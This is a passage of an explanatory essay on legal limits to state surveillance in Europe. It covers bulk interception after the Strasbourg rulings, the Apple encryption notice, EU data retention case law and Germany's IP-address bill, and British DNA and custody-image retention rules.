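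They did not ban bulk interception. According to Milford (2021), the court left states wide discretion over whether to have such a system and less over its safeguards. A national law must now cover eight matters:

1. The grounds for authorising bulk interception
2. The circumstances in which the state may intercept a person's communications
3. The procedure for authorisation, which must involve a body independent of the executive
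4. The procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. The precautions for sharing it with others
6. The limits on how long agencies may intercept and store it, and when they must destroy it
7. Supervision by an independent authority
8. Independent review afterwards

The ruling came almost five years after Parliament had replaced the law found in breach of the Convention, and the double lock already met the ruling's most important requirement. The government did add one safeguard, under which agencies now need a judicial commissioner's approval before they search bulk intercepts for confidential journalistic material or a journalist's sources. This restricts what analysts may read without changing how much the agencies collect.

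### The 2024 amendments and the Apple case

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 mostly loosened the rules. It created a lighter procedure for holding bulk datasets in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, and it lets ministers require some companies to give notice of technical changes that could hinder access to data. But agencies now need a double-lock warrant to examine certain datasets that other organisations hold, and phone and internet companies must report certain data breaches.

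The judicial commissioners and inspectors work in the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records a dispute over the new dataset rules. The government's draft guidance suggested that using a dataset to build machine learning models might count towards treating it as low-privacy. The office replied that, depending on the model's purpose, such use might count against doing so.

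The main current dispute is over technical capability notices, which ministers can use to make a company keep the ability to hand over readable data. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature stores encryption keys only on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read most of what they keep in its cloud. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025, after reports of a notice. The government refused to confirm or deny the notice for almost two years, even after America's director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Newspapers then reported a second order.

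On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). The tribunal found that confirming the notice would tell Britain's adversaries nothing they could not learn elsewhere. The government responded that the notice only requires Apple to maintain its existing ability to help investigators. Apple and a group of campaigners have sued, and the judges heard some of the evidence in sessions closed to them. The judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) does not decide whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027.

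### Are procedural safeguards a real limit?

The case for safeguards starts with the need for intelligence agencies to look for threats they do not yet know about, which Germany's Constitutional Court accepted in 2020. Requiring individual suspicion would end bulk interception, and governments were unlikely to accept that. Independent approval at least forces officials to justify their requests to someone who can refuse them. In 2024 the judicial commissioners refused 13 applications out of several thousand and raised questions about another 93. Most of those 93 went ahead, some only after the applicant revised the request. In 2023 a foreign secretary denied the commissioner documents, but he challenged the decision and received them the following year.

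The sharpest criticism came from a Grand Chamber judge, Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque. He agreed that Britain had violated Article 8 but thought the majority should have required reasonable suspicion. He argued that bulk interception treats everyone as a potential suspect and that the judgment had "opened the gates" for an electronic Big Brother in Europe. Three other judges who voted against Britain wrote that the court had missed a chance to defend privacy fully. Earlier cases support the complaint that the court had shifted its position. In 1978 it approved of a law partly because the law banned general surveillance. Woods (2015), in *Zakharov v Russia, Grand Chamber re-affirms case law on state surveillance*, observed that in *Kennedy v. United Kingdom* (2010) the court still suggested that states should not acquire vast amounts of data indiscriminately.

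The British figures mostly support the dissenters on the quantity of surveillance. Agencies obtained 3,058 targeted interception warrants in 2024, about six times the yearly number of telephone and postal warrants in the 1970s. The comparison is rough because the new figure covers the whole United Kingdom and people now communicate far more, but half a century of clearer law plainly did not keep interception down. The commissioners also approved all 27 bulk interception warrants they considered. The law requires each bulk warrant to list the purposes for which analysts may examine the material, but this restricts very little, since IPCO found that agencies cite the full range of purposes in the vast majority of cases.

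Safeguards do constrain individual decisions, such as whether an analyst may look for a reporter's source. This protection is valuable, particularly to reporters. It limits how a surveillance system is used, and it depends on inspectors whose budget fell by about 4% in 2025 while requests for metadata kept rising.

### Zakharov and Russia's exit

Russia's written rules were stricter than Britain's. Its 1993 constitution required a court order to intercept a phone call, 23 years before Parliament passed the double lock. But Russian mobile operators had to install equipment that connected their networks directly to the FSB, the domestic security service, so its officers could listen without showing anyone a court order. British agencies normally needed a company's help to tap a line, so they had to show it a warrant.

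Roman Zakharov, an editor in St Petersburg, sued three mobile operators over this equipment in 2003. Russian courts rejected his claim because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his calls. The European Court of Human Rights applied *Klass* and did not require such proof. In *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), its Grand Chamber found unanimously that Russian law lacked adequate safeguards. Direct access made abuse easy, judges did not properly scrutinise the orders they issued, and the prosecutors who supervised interception were not independent enough.

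The *Zakharov* judgment came on 4 December 2015. Ten days later President Vladimir Putin signed a law allowing Russia's Constitutional Court to declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable. Legislators had started work on the law before the judgment, largely because of other cases, including a €1.9 billion award to shareholders of the oil company Yukos, so *Zakharov* did not cause it. In 2020 Russia wrote the power into its constitution. Constitutional entrenchment can therefore shield a government from legal limits, as well as make those limits harder to remove.

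Russia then expanded the system with the Yarovaya laws of July 2016, which required phone companies to store metadata for three years and the content of calls and messages for up to six months. Britain's retention laws have never covered content. The Yarovaya laws also required messaging services to give the FSB what it needed to decrypt users' messages.

The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia stopped being a party to the Convention that September. The court can still rule on events before then. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) it condemned the 2016 laws, partly because forcing the messaging service Telegram to decrypt some users' end-to-end encrypted chats would weaken encryption for everyone. Russia ignores such rulings, but British courts must take them into account, so the judgment may influence the Apple case.

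Both countries had accepted Article 8 of the Convention and the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights, but they responded differently when they lost cases there. British ministers wanted to be seen to comply, and after 2000 British judges could apply the Convention themselves. In Russia, neither the courts nor the parliament would restrain the FSB, and the Committee of Ministers could not do so from outside. The Committee's one severe sanction, expulsion from the Council of Europe, also harmed the people it was meant to protect, because Russians can no longer take complaints about new surveillance to the Court.

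### Could Britain leave?

British political support for the Convention is weakening too. *Tory MPs Told To Sign Pledge Supporting Leaving The ECHR* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reports that Conservative MPs received a pledge to sign in support of leaving it. Ten days later their leader, Kemi Badenoch, required every Conservative candidate at the next general election to commit to leaving, according to *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR* (Self, 2026). The reports do not connect this to surveillance.

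If Britain left the Convention, the Investigatory Powers Act would stay in force, and the double lock, the commissioner and the tribunal would remain. But a bare majority in Parliament could abolish them without risking a defeat at the European Court of Human Rights. The EU would have some leverage, because its 2020 trade agreement with Britain allows it to end their cooperation on policing, including the exchange of DNA and fingerprint data, if Britain leaves the Convention.

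## Data retention and the EU Court of Justice

The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg is more powerful than the human rights court in Strasbourg. It can annul EU laws, and national judges must set aside any statute that conflicts with EU law. In 2014 it annulled a law that made phone and internet companies store metadata about nearly everyone in the EU. It has since ruled repeatedly that governments may not order such storage to fight crime. Several governments still order something close to it, mostly by stretching exceptions that the court allowed, and the court has started to loosen its own rule.

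### The 2006 directive

On 11 March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Two weeks later EU leaders called for common rules on storing communications records. Governments were still arguing over a draft when suicide bombers killed 52 people in London on 7 July 2005. Britain, which had just taken over the EU's rotating presidency, made data retention a priority. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a directive that September. The European Parliament approved an amended version in December by 378 votes to 197, and the directive became law in March 2006.

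The Data Retention Directive covered phone calls, text messages, internet access, email and internet telephony. Companies had to record who contacted whom, when, for how long and with what kind of device, and where a mobile phone was when the call began. If a man phoned his lawyer from a bus, his phone company would store both numbers, the time and length of the call, and the mast his phone was using. Under the directive, it could not store what they said.

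Each country chose a storage period between six months and two years. *Towards new EU data retention rules*, a European Parliament briefing by González Vidal and Mildebrath, gives the purpose as investigating and prosecuting serious crime. But the directive let each country define serious crime and did not require a judge to approve police requests.

### Germany's 2010 ruling

Some national courts ruled against data retention before the EU court did. Romania's Constitutional Court struck down the country's law in 2009, and the Czech court did the same in 2011. The most influential of these rulings came from Germany, where nearly 35,000 people had complained about a law requiring data to be stored for six months.

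On 2 March 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled the German law and ordered companies to delete the data at once. The judges held that a law could require six months' storage if it demanded very strong data security, limited police access to serious crimes and made the use of the data transparent. The German law fell short of these conditions. The judges also warned that the state must not record everything citizens do, and said this prohibition was part of Germany's constitutional identity, which the country has to defend within the EU too.

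The court was more lenient about storing IP addresses. An IP address is the number that identifies an internet connection, and providers often give a household a new one every day or so. Only the provider can say which customer had a given address at a given time. The judges thought storing this one link was much less intrusive than storing nearly all of a person's contacts.

Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who had returned as justice minister in 2009, was one of the complainants and blocked a replacement law. In 2012 the Commission sued Germany for failing to carry out the directive and asked for a fine of more than €315,000 a day. It dropped the case in 2014, after the EU Court of Justice struck down the directive.

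### Digital Rights Ireland

The Court of Justice ruled on 8 April 2014, in cases brought by the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and by more than 11,000 people in Austria. The judges applied the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy and personal data and has had the same legal rank as the EU treaties since 2009. Every member state would have to agree to change the Charter.

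They began with what the data reveals. Taken together, call records and locations can show where people live, how they spend their days and whom they see. Storing that information interferes with privacy even if no official ever looks at it, and the judges thought people might feel under constant surveillance. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, so the case depended on whether the directive went further than strictly necessary. The judges gave several reasons for finding that it did:

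- It covered people with no connection to crime, including those who owed their clients professional secrecy, such as lawyers.
- It set no objective limits on which officials could see the data, and required no prior review by a court or independent body.
- It allowed storage for up to two years without tying the period to how useful each kind of data was.
- It did not require companies to protect the data well enough, or to keep it inside the EU.

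The court annulled the directive with effect from the day it was passed, but national retention laws were separate statutes and remained in force. The ruling also left open whether blanket storage was itself unlawful, or only blanket storage with such weak safeguards. Governments preferred the second reading, and Britain passed its emergency act of 2014 on that basis.

### Tele2 and Watson

The day after the ruling, the telecom company Tele2 told the Swedish regulator that it would stop storing the data. The regulator ordered it to continue. The Court of Justice heard that dispute together with a challenge by British members of Parliament to the emergency act, and decided both in December 2016.

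Governments argued that with the directive gone, retention was a national matter, but the court disagreed. A 2002 directive on electronic privacy makes communications confidential and lets member states create exceptions. The court held that a national retention law is such an exception and so must respect the Charter. It then settled the question that *Digital Rights Ireland* had left open, ruling that EU law forbids the "general and indiscriminate" retention of metadata to fight crime, even serious crime and even with good safeguards.

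The court did allow targeted retention. A government could, for example, make companies store the data of people linked to serious crime, or of phones in areas where the risk of such crime was high. Police would normally need approval from a court or independent body before seeing the data.

The ruling is good evidence that this limit could withstand an emergency, at least in court. Terrorist attacks had led to the directive, yet the court made its rule stricter 13 months after terrorists killed 130 people in Paris and two days after a man drove a lorry into a Berlin Christmas market.

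### The 2020 ruling and its exceptions

Governments did not accept this. The next major ruling, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), covered French and Belgian rules and is named after a French digital rights group that had challenged France's. France and others argued that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. The court replied that a law ordering companies to store or hand over data still falls under EU law, whatever its purpose. But it also allowed general retention to protect national security, which it ranked above fighting crime. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, write that this was when the court "started to cave in" to governments. They work for digital rights groups, but their description is fair on this point, because governments could now order the kind of storage that the court had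 twice condemned.

Under the Court's case law, more revealing data requires a more important purpose. Mildebrath and González Vidal set out most of these requirements in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*. EU law treats traffic data (records of who contacted whom, when and for how long) separately from location data, though both are metadata.

| What companies may have to keep | For which purpose | On which conditions |
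|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | National security | A serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable; an order limited in time, though renewable; review by a court or independent body whose decision binds |
| Traffic and location data of selected people or places | Serious crime, or national security | Objective and non-discriminatory criteria; no longer than strictly necessary |
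| Existing traffic and location data, frozen by an order | Serious crime, or national security | A particular investigation; a short period |
| Everyone's IP addresses | Serious crime, or national security | No longer than strictly necessary |
| Everyone's IP addresses, kept strictly apart from other data | Any crime, since 2024 | Storage that rules out precise conclusions about a person's private life |
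| Customers' names and other identity details | Any crime | Clear legal rules, but no need for a special threat |

The third row describes what lawyers call a quick freeze. If a woman disappears on Monday, police can order her phone company on Tuesday not to delete her records. They can look at the records once they have the legal grounds. A freeze saves only data that the company has not already deleted.

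The French case also concerned algorithms that scan everyone's metadata for patterns linked to terrorism. The court allowed this only for national security and for a limited time. The models could not be self-learning and had to use criteria that people set in advance, and a person had to check every match before officials acted on it.

### France's lasting threat

France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had asked the EU court for its ruling and then had to apply it. According to the Conseil d'État's *Connection data* (2021), the French government asked it to declare that the EU judges had exceeded their powers. In its decision of 21 April 2021, the Council of State refused, which avoided an open conflict. But it held that the French constitution remained supreme in France, and that it would check whether the EU rules endangered the state's constitutional duty to prevent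 and prosecute crime.

It then found that France faced a threat to national security serious enough to justify storing everyone's data. It ordered the government to reassess the threat regularly, subject to review by the administrative courts. It also gave the prime minister six months to change the rules on intelligence agencies' access to the data, because the commission that reviewed their requests could only advise.

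The ruling also preserved most of what the police wanted. The Council of State agreed that France could not order general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. But it dismissed targeted retention as unworkable, reasoning that nobody can know in advance who will commit a crime or where. It instead let investigators freeze data that companies already held for national security. A detective investigating a burglary ring could then use records stored because of the terrorist threat.

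In 2022 the Court of Justice rejected that kind of transfer in the case of Graham Dwyer, an Irish architect convicted of murder partly on phone records. It held that police cannot use data stored for national security to investigate crime, which is a less important objective. Mildebrath and González Vidal note that the French mechanism still appears to allow such use.

The prime minister signed the first order for general retention under the new system in October 2021, for one year, and a second followed in October 2022. In November 2026 Berthélémy and Lund described retention for national security in France as de facto permanent. If retention has run without a break, the government must have renewed the first order five times. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the scholar L. M. Landerer, who writes that French prosecutors have continuously affirmed a threat to national security since 1994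 and that France is "creatively exploiting" the exception.

France's claim that it faces a terrorist threat is reasonable, but a threat that has lasted more than 30 years can hardly serve as a condition for an exceptional measure. Periodic review has some value because a court could in theory find that the danger has passed, though a judge would need unusual confidence to rule that the country is safe from attack.

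In *France's highest court validates mass surveillance in the long term*, a statement published by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), La Quadrature du Net objected that the Council of State had stretched the definition of national security to include drug trafficking, economic espionage and undeclared demonstrations. This broad definition may be a bigger problem than the length of the terrorist threat, because it could allow retention to continue even if terrorism in France ended.

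### Denmark and Belgium

Denmark's government acknowledged in 2017 that its retention rules conflicted with *Tele2*, but kept them until a new law took effect in March 2022. The new law lets the justice minister order general retention for national security for up to a year at a time. Berthélémy and Lund say this has become permanent in practice, as in France. The law also provides for targeted retention, for example in areas where crime is at least one and a half times the national average.

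Belgium has tried harder to target data retention. Its Constitutional Court annulled one retention law after *Digital Rights Ireland* and another after the 2020 ruling. The third, passed in July 2022, selects places by crime rate. A judicial district qualifies if police have recorded an average of at least three serious offences a year for every 1,000 residents, and companies must store data there for longer if the rate is higher. The law also covers places such as airports and railway stations.

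The criteria are objective, as the Court of Justice required, but the threshold is so low that they cover almost the entire country. Mildebrath and González Vidal quote EDRi's view that the Belgian and Danish schemes are "general and indiscriminate data retention in disguise". Belgium's Constitutional Court nevertheless upheld most of the law in 2024, including the geographical rules, and did not ask the Court of Justice about them. The Court of Justice has therefore had no chance to rule on how much of a country a targeted scheme may cover.

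These governments generally passed public laws that used the court's vocabulary and kept roughly the same coverage as before, rather than defying the court in secret, as the Bush administration had defied FISA. Some officials blamed the judges for not understanding police work. A 2023 French Senate report doubted this, because about 20 governments had explained their practical needs to the court in its most important retention cases.

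Enforcement is also weak. The Commission sued Sweden and Germany for storing too little data under the 2006 directive, and Sweden paid €3 million. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to act against countries that had kept laws based on the annulled directive, and digital rights groups still want it to. Enforcement of the limit has depended on campaigners and telecom companies willing to litigate for years.

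### The second La Quadrature du Net ruling

A French agency, formerly called Hadopi, sends warnings to people who illegally share films and music online. Copyright holders collect the IP addresses of file-sharers, and the agency asks internet providers for the customers' names. La Quadrature du Net argued that this was unlawful, because the 2020 ruling allowed the general storage of IP addresses only for serious purposes, and copying a film is not a serious crime.

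On 30 April 2024 the full court ruled for France. It reasoned that IP addresses threaten privacy mainly when combined with other data, such as the websites a person visited. If a provider must keep each category of data in a separate system, with a watertight barrier between the systems, an IP address reveals only who was using a connection. Keeping the addresses is then no longer a serious interference with privacy, so fighting any crime can justify it. The court added that an IP address may be the only way to identify someone who commits a crime entirely online.

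Commentators disagree about whether this overturned the earlier rule or only refined it. The German lawyers Maurer and Tuchtfeld think the court underestimated the intrusion and neglected milder methods, according to Mildebrath and González Vidal. Joachim Herrmann, Bavaria's interior minister, supports the ruling and does not think a quick freeze can replace storage. Either way, the court's test changed in practice. In 2016 the court asked whether the state was storing data about innocent people, and in 2024 it also asked how companies arranged the data. Blanket storage could then be lawful for petty offences if the storage systems were well engineered.

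### The Szpunar opinion

Maciej Szpunar, the court's Advocate General in that case, had urged it to take this approach. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide. On 3 September 2026, Szpunar went further in case C-661/24, a challenge to parts of Belgium's 2022 law.

The case concerns rules under which companies store metadata to detect fraud, misuse of their networks and security breaches. According to the Court of Justice's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Szpunar thinks several of these rules break EU law because they cover a very broad set of data without requiring real separation, and let companies decide some of what to store and for how long. He also thinks a Belgian court could not keep the rules in force temporarily if they are unlawful.

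His proposal to extend the reasoning about IP addresses to all traffic and location data matters more. A government could then order general retention, including for ordinary policing, if companies kept the categories of data apart for the whole storage period and nobody could draw precise conclusions about users' private lives. Storage would still have to be limited to what is strictly necessary.

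Szpunar's practical argument has some force. Under the present rules, a provider may need one set of data for national security, another for serious crime and a third for minor crime, with much of the same information in each. A hacker could steal any extra copy, or an employee could misuse it. One set with good internal barriers could be safer. Berthélémy and Lund answer that the complexity comes from the exceptions the court has added since 2020, and that the court could simplify the law just as well by going back to its original rule.

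Separation works much better for IP addresses than for location data. Knowing which household had a certain IP address on Tuesday evening reveals little by itself. A month of one phone's locations shows where its owner sleeps, works and worships, even if the company stores the call records separately. To meet Szpunar's condition, companies would have to break up the location data so that nobody could follow one phone through it, but investigators usually want the data because it lets them follow a phone. The condition would therefore rule out most useful location data unless the court interpreted it loosely.

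The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had already argued that the 2024 reasoning cannot justify storing more revealing kinds of data. The opinion does not bind the judges, who began deliberating in September and had not given judgment by 20 November 2026.

### Germany's third attempt

Germany passed a second retention law in 2015, which required providers to store call records for ten weeks and location data for four. In June 2017, days before the requirement was due to apply, a court in Münster ruled for a provider that had challenged the law, and the regulator stopped enforcing it. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2022 that the law was incompatible with EU law. Mandatory retention has therefore not operated in Germany since 2010, which makes Germany the clearest case of a limit on retention that has lasted.

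The current coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD wants to change that, using the opening for IP addresses. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), a bill the government sent to the Bundestag in June, would require internet providers to keep for three months a record of which customer had which IP address and when. Where several customers share an address, providers would also store the port number, which distinguishes their connections. Providers could not store content or the websites people visit under this duty, and would have to keep the retained data separate from other customer data.

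The bill cites the German ruling of 2010 and the EU ruling of 2024 as permission. It would also repeal what is left of the 2015 retention rules and introduce a quick freeze for other metadata. Prosecutors could order a freeze for up to three months, and a court could extend it by another three.

Police would need only an initial suspicion of any crime, not a judge's order, to ask who had used an IP address. The intelligence services could ask too. The Bundesrat (2026) welcomed the bill in June but asked that state intelligence services be allowed to order data freezes. It also suggested that state police should need a judge's order to obtain traffic data when preventing dangers. The Bundesregierung (2026) rejected both proposals in July.

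Experts disagreed strongly about the bill at a hearing of the Bundestag's legal committee on 7 October, according to the Bundestag's *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026). The Pirate Party, which opposes the bill, gives a fuller account in *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026). Niko Härting of the German Bar Association thought the three-month period was arbitrary and objected that police could use the data to investigate insults. Jürgen Bering of the civil rights organisation GFF wanted the government to show why a shorter period or a quick freeze would not be enough. Christoph Brill of the journalists' union warned that the bill could inhibit investigative reporting, because journalists could not know how a court would weigh the interests in a particular case.

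Storage could also last longer than three months. The technology industry association Bitkom points out that the period starts when a customer stops using an address, and some connections keep the same address for weeks or months. The Bundestag had not voted on the bill by 16 November 2026.

### Does retention help to solve crimes?

The police argument for data retention is strongest for crimes that happen online. If an American platform finds that someone in Germany has uploaded images of child abuse, it reports the IP address and time to a clearing house in the United States, which alerts the German federal police. By the time an officer asks the provider for the customer's name, the provider may have deleted it, since German providers keep this information for a few days at most. A quick freeze cannot recover deleted data. Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and prosecutors,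 report that companies routinely delete traffic data before requests arrive. The detectives' union BDK accepts that data protection is important, but argues that it must not become a structural protection for offenders.

The federal police examined about 66,000 such reports from 2022. In around 24% of them, the address was already more than eight days old when the report reached Germany. But the police also found that 14 days of storage would have allowed them to identify a connection in about 85% of cases, and 26 days in about 90%. For these crimes, extending storage from 26 days to three months could therefore add at most ten percentage points. The government replies that the figures are not typical and that police often learn of other crimes, such as online fraud, much later. That is plausible, but it has given no comparable figures for those crimes. The bill has no sunset clause and does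 not require a separate evaluation of the storage duty.

There is even less evidence for retention in general. In a 2020 study for the Commission, police forces could not provide reliable statistics on how often metadata had been decisive, although interviews suggested that it had helped in some cases. Criminologists at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg compared German clear-up rates before and after the 2010 ruling and found no decline that they could trace to the missing data. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights had "no doubt" that such data could be important to the police, but acknowledged that no empirical data had demonstrated this.

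Mildebrath and González Vidal report one more favourable result, from a 2026 academic study of 11 EU countries between 2000 and 2019. Total crime began to fall a year or more after a country introduced retention, and the fall grew over time. The study attributes this to deterrence, because people thought the state was watching, rather than to arrests. The result deserves some weight because the study is the first of its kind, but many other things changed in those two decades, and most of the countries adopted retention within a few years of each other, which makes its effect difficult to separate. A deterrent effect would also be awkward for supporters of retention, because the court objected to it in 2014 partly on the grounds that people who feel watched may behave differently even when they are doing nothing wrong.

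Digital rights groups argue that police already have plenty of data. Companies keep some records for billing and security, and since August 2026 an EU regulation has let police in one member state order a provider in another to preserve or hand over electronic evidence. But companies keep less than they used to, and they cannot hand over records they never kept. Police mostly ask for recent data. In figures that governments gave the Commission for its 2011 review of the directive, about 70% of the data police requested was no more than three months old, and about 90% was no more than six months old. This supports storing data for a short time rather than not at all, and it is hard to reconcile with Italy's rules, under which companies in practice keep phone and internet metadata for six years for cases of terrorism and organised crime.

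Large stores of metadata can also mislead investigators. In 2019 Denmark reviewed more than 10,000 criminal cases after police discovered that their software had left out or distorted some phone data, and prosecutors stopped using location evidence for two months.

### Plans for a new EU law

The Commission has been preparing new EU rules since 2023, when it set up an expert group on police access to data. The group concluded that the EU needed a common retention law. The Commission planned to finish its impact assessment in early 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. When González Vidal and Mildebrath described the plans in July, the Commission had published neither the assessment nor a proposal. They thought the prospects had become less certain because at least one influential government had reservations.

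Most governments want data stored for about a year, and for at least six months, which is within the range the 2006 directive set. The 15 governments that answered a 2025 survey considered targeted retention insufficient and agreed that national security should stay outside EU law. If they achieved that, France and Denmark might no longer have to justify general retention to the Court of Justice. The court in Strasbourg could still hear complaints, but it already accepts bulk interception with safeguards. Telecom companies mainly want one set of rules and compensation for the cost.

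A new directive could not overrule the court on retention for fighting crime, because the court's limits rest on the Charter. If the judges reject Szpunar's proposal in C-661/24, they would probably annul a directive ordering general retention of traffic and location data, as they annulled the earlier one in 2014. If they accept it, the Commission could propose storing everyone's metadata again, provided that companies keep it in separate compartments.

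## DNA, fingerprint and identity databases in Britain and India

Legal limits on surveillance might last longer when officials have to destroy the data, because some data is hard to replace. Police who destroy a man's DNA sample have to arrest him again to get another. Phone records are easier to replace because people keep making calls, so companies can have a year of records again a year after a government regains the power to order retention. Britain has destroyed millions of DNA samples and an identity register, but its police still hold large numbers of photographs despite a 2012 court ruling that keeping them was unlawful. India's Supreme Court restricted the uses of a biometric database of more than a billion people but left the database in place.

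### S. and Marper v. United Kingdom

In January 2001 police in South Yorkshire arrested an 11-year-old boy, known as S., for attempted robbery. Two months later they arrested Michael Marper for harassing his partner. They took fingerprints and DNA from both. A court acquitted S., and prosecutors dropped Marper's case after the couple reconciled. New Law Journal's *Law reports* (2008) records that neither had previous convictions.

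Until 2001 the police had to destroy the records of people who were cleared, but they often did not. Inspectors estimated in 2000 that up to 50,000 profiles on the national DNA database should have been deleted. Parliament responded in May 2001 by making it lawful to keep such records, and South Yorkshire Police refused to delete those of S. and Marper.

British courts sided with the police, but in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008) the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that keeping the records violated Article 8. The judges distinguished the sample, a swab of cells containing a person's whole genetic code, from the profile, a short string of numbers that a laboratory derives from it. A sample can reveal illnesses, and even a profile can help police find someone's relatives or guess at their ethnic origin.

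The court accepted that the databases helped to catch criminals, so the case depended on whether the power to keep people's DNA was proportionate. The court called that power "blanket and indiscriminate". The police could indefinitely keep the DNA of anyone, of any age, whom they arrested for a recordable offence, a category that covers most crimes and some very minor ones. No independent body reviewed the decision to keep it. The judges also worried about stigma, because the law treated innocent people like convicts.

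According to government figures, the police had matched about 8,500 people to crime scenes using profiles they would once have deleted. The cases included 114 murders. But the figures did not show how many matches led to convictions, or how many of those convictions depended on having kept an innocent person's profile.

### The Protection of Freedoms Act

The police destroyed S.'s and Marper's own records that December, according to a British government report to the Council of Europe. They kept everyone else's for years. The Labour government passed a law in April 2010 that would have let them hold most unconvicted adults' profiles for six years, but it lost power a month later and the rule never took effect. The new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had campaigned for something closer to Scotland's stricter system, and its Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 set these rules for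 England and Wales:

| Person with no earlier conviction | How long police can keep the DNA profile and fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Adult convicted of a recordable offence | Indefinitely |
| Child convicted of a less serious offence | Five years plus the length of any custodial sentence, or indefinitely if that sentence is five years or more |
| Charged with a serious offence but not convicted | Three years, which a judge can extend by two |
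| Arrested for a serious offence but not charged | Three years if an independent commissioner agrees, which a judge can extend by two; otherwise not at all |
| Arrested for or charged with a less serious offence but not convicted | Only until police have checked for matches with other crimes |

Whatever the outcome of the case, the police must normally destroy the sample itself within six months.

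In *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report*, the minister Brokenshire (2013) told Parliament that the government had deleted 1,766,000 DNA profiles and 1,672,000 fingerprint records. According to a fuller version of the statement in Parallel Parliament's *DNA and Fingerprint Databases* (2013), 480,000 of the profiles came from children, and officials had also destroyed 7,753,000 DNA samples. Most of the samples belonged to people whose profiles stayed on the database, so the number of samples destroyed is a poor measure of how many people's records the police deleted.

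Some of the deletion was also incomplete. Brokenshire had acknowledged in 2011 that laboratories processed profiles in batches and could not easily remove one person's raw results, so they would keep the batches without names. In theory, someone could still have linked a result back to a person.

A year later, the government said the deletions had not reduced the number of matches with crime scenes. This is weak evidence that innocent people's profiles were useless, because police were adding convicted offenders' profiles at the same time, including those of 6,800 murderers and sex offenders. The database still held profiles of about 6.03 million people in March 2024, according to the Scottish Government.

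The act has held up well since, and governments of both main parties have kept its basic rules. Police must delete records when its time limits expire unless they act to keep them. ID Tech Wire's *UK report sheds light on authorities' management of biometric evidence* describes how counter-terrorism officials had to delete the records of 450 people after errors and delays. A drawback of such strict deadlines is that many of those people may have been of interest to the police.

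Parliament has loosened the separate rules for national security. Since 2019 a chief constable has been able to keep an unconvicted person's biometrics for up to five years at a time, instead of two. During the Covid-19 pandemic ministers extended the deadlines in such cases because the officers who reviewed them were short-staffed. The extension expired, and the ordinary criminal rules did not change.

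The history *Was this an ending?* argues that stricter rules on erasing records helped to secure the database's future. This seems right, and it may explain why the police have accepted the act: they gave up the records of people who were not convicted but kept those of convicts for life. The Strasbourg court has since also questioned keeping convicts' records for life, ruling in 2020 against the indefinite retention of a drink-driver's DNA, fingerprints and photograph in Northern Ireland.

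### Custody photographs

Police photograph almost everyone they detain at a station. In June 2012 the High Court ruled in the case of two people, one of them a 12-year-old boy, whom London's police had photographed but never prosecuted. It held that the police had violated Article 8 by keeping the photographs under a policy that barely distinguished the two from convicted people. The court gave the police a reasonable time to change the policy, which it said meant "months, not years".

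The Home Office published a new policy on police photographs in February 2017. Biometric Update's *UK police told to remove images of innocent people from police database* reports that unconvicted people can apply to have their images deleted, and that police should normally agree unless they have an exceptional reason to refuse. The Home Office decided against checking every photograph because the Police National Database did not link the pictures to records of how each case ended. Someone arrested by mistake therefore has to know that police kept their picture and ask for its removal, whereas they don't have to do anything under the DNA rules.

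Facial recognition meanwhile made the photographs much more useful. Police added it to the national database in 2013, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, and now run about 25,000 searches a month. For example, an officer uploads a still from a shop's camera, and the software lists the most similar faces. That evaluation gives a total of about 19 million custody images, while POST, Parliament's science research office, counts more than 16.5 million facial records.

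Nobody knows how many of these images are unlawful. Fraser Sampson, then the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, told a newspaper in 2023 that the number was "well over" three million. Officials had told him that the database could not delete in bulk. He replied that this "can't possibly be a defence because you built it", Infosecurity Magazine reports. Scotland's commissioner, Brian Plastow, later wrote of "hundreds of thousands", according to Computer Weekly. Police chiefs and the Home Office began a national programme on the images in October 2023.

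In November 2026, police inspectors again found custody images that forces should have deleted. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that some investigators did not know a facial recognition match was only a lead, and that the software wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often. An old custody photograph therefore creates a small risk of wrongful arrest for someone the police never charged.

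The government promised legislation that month. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces new safeguards and an independent watchdog. William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked which safeguards Parliament would put in the statute and which it would leave to a code of practice. The answer matters for custody images because police have had a policy on them since 2017 but no statutory deadline like the one that forced deletions from the DNA database.

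### Identity cards and the register

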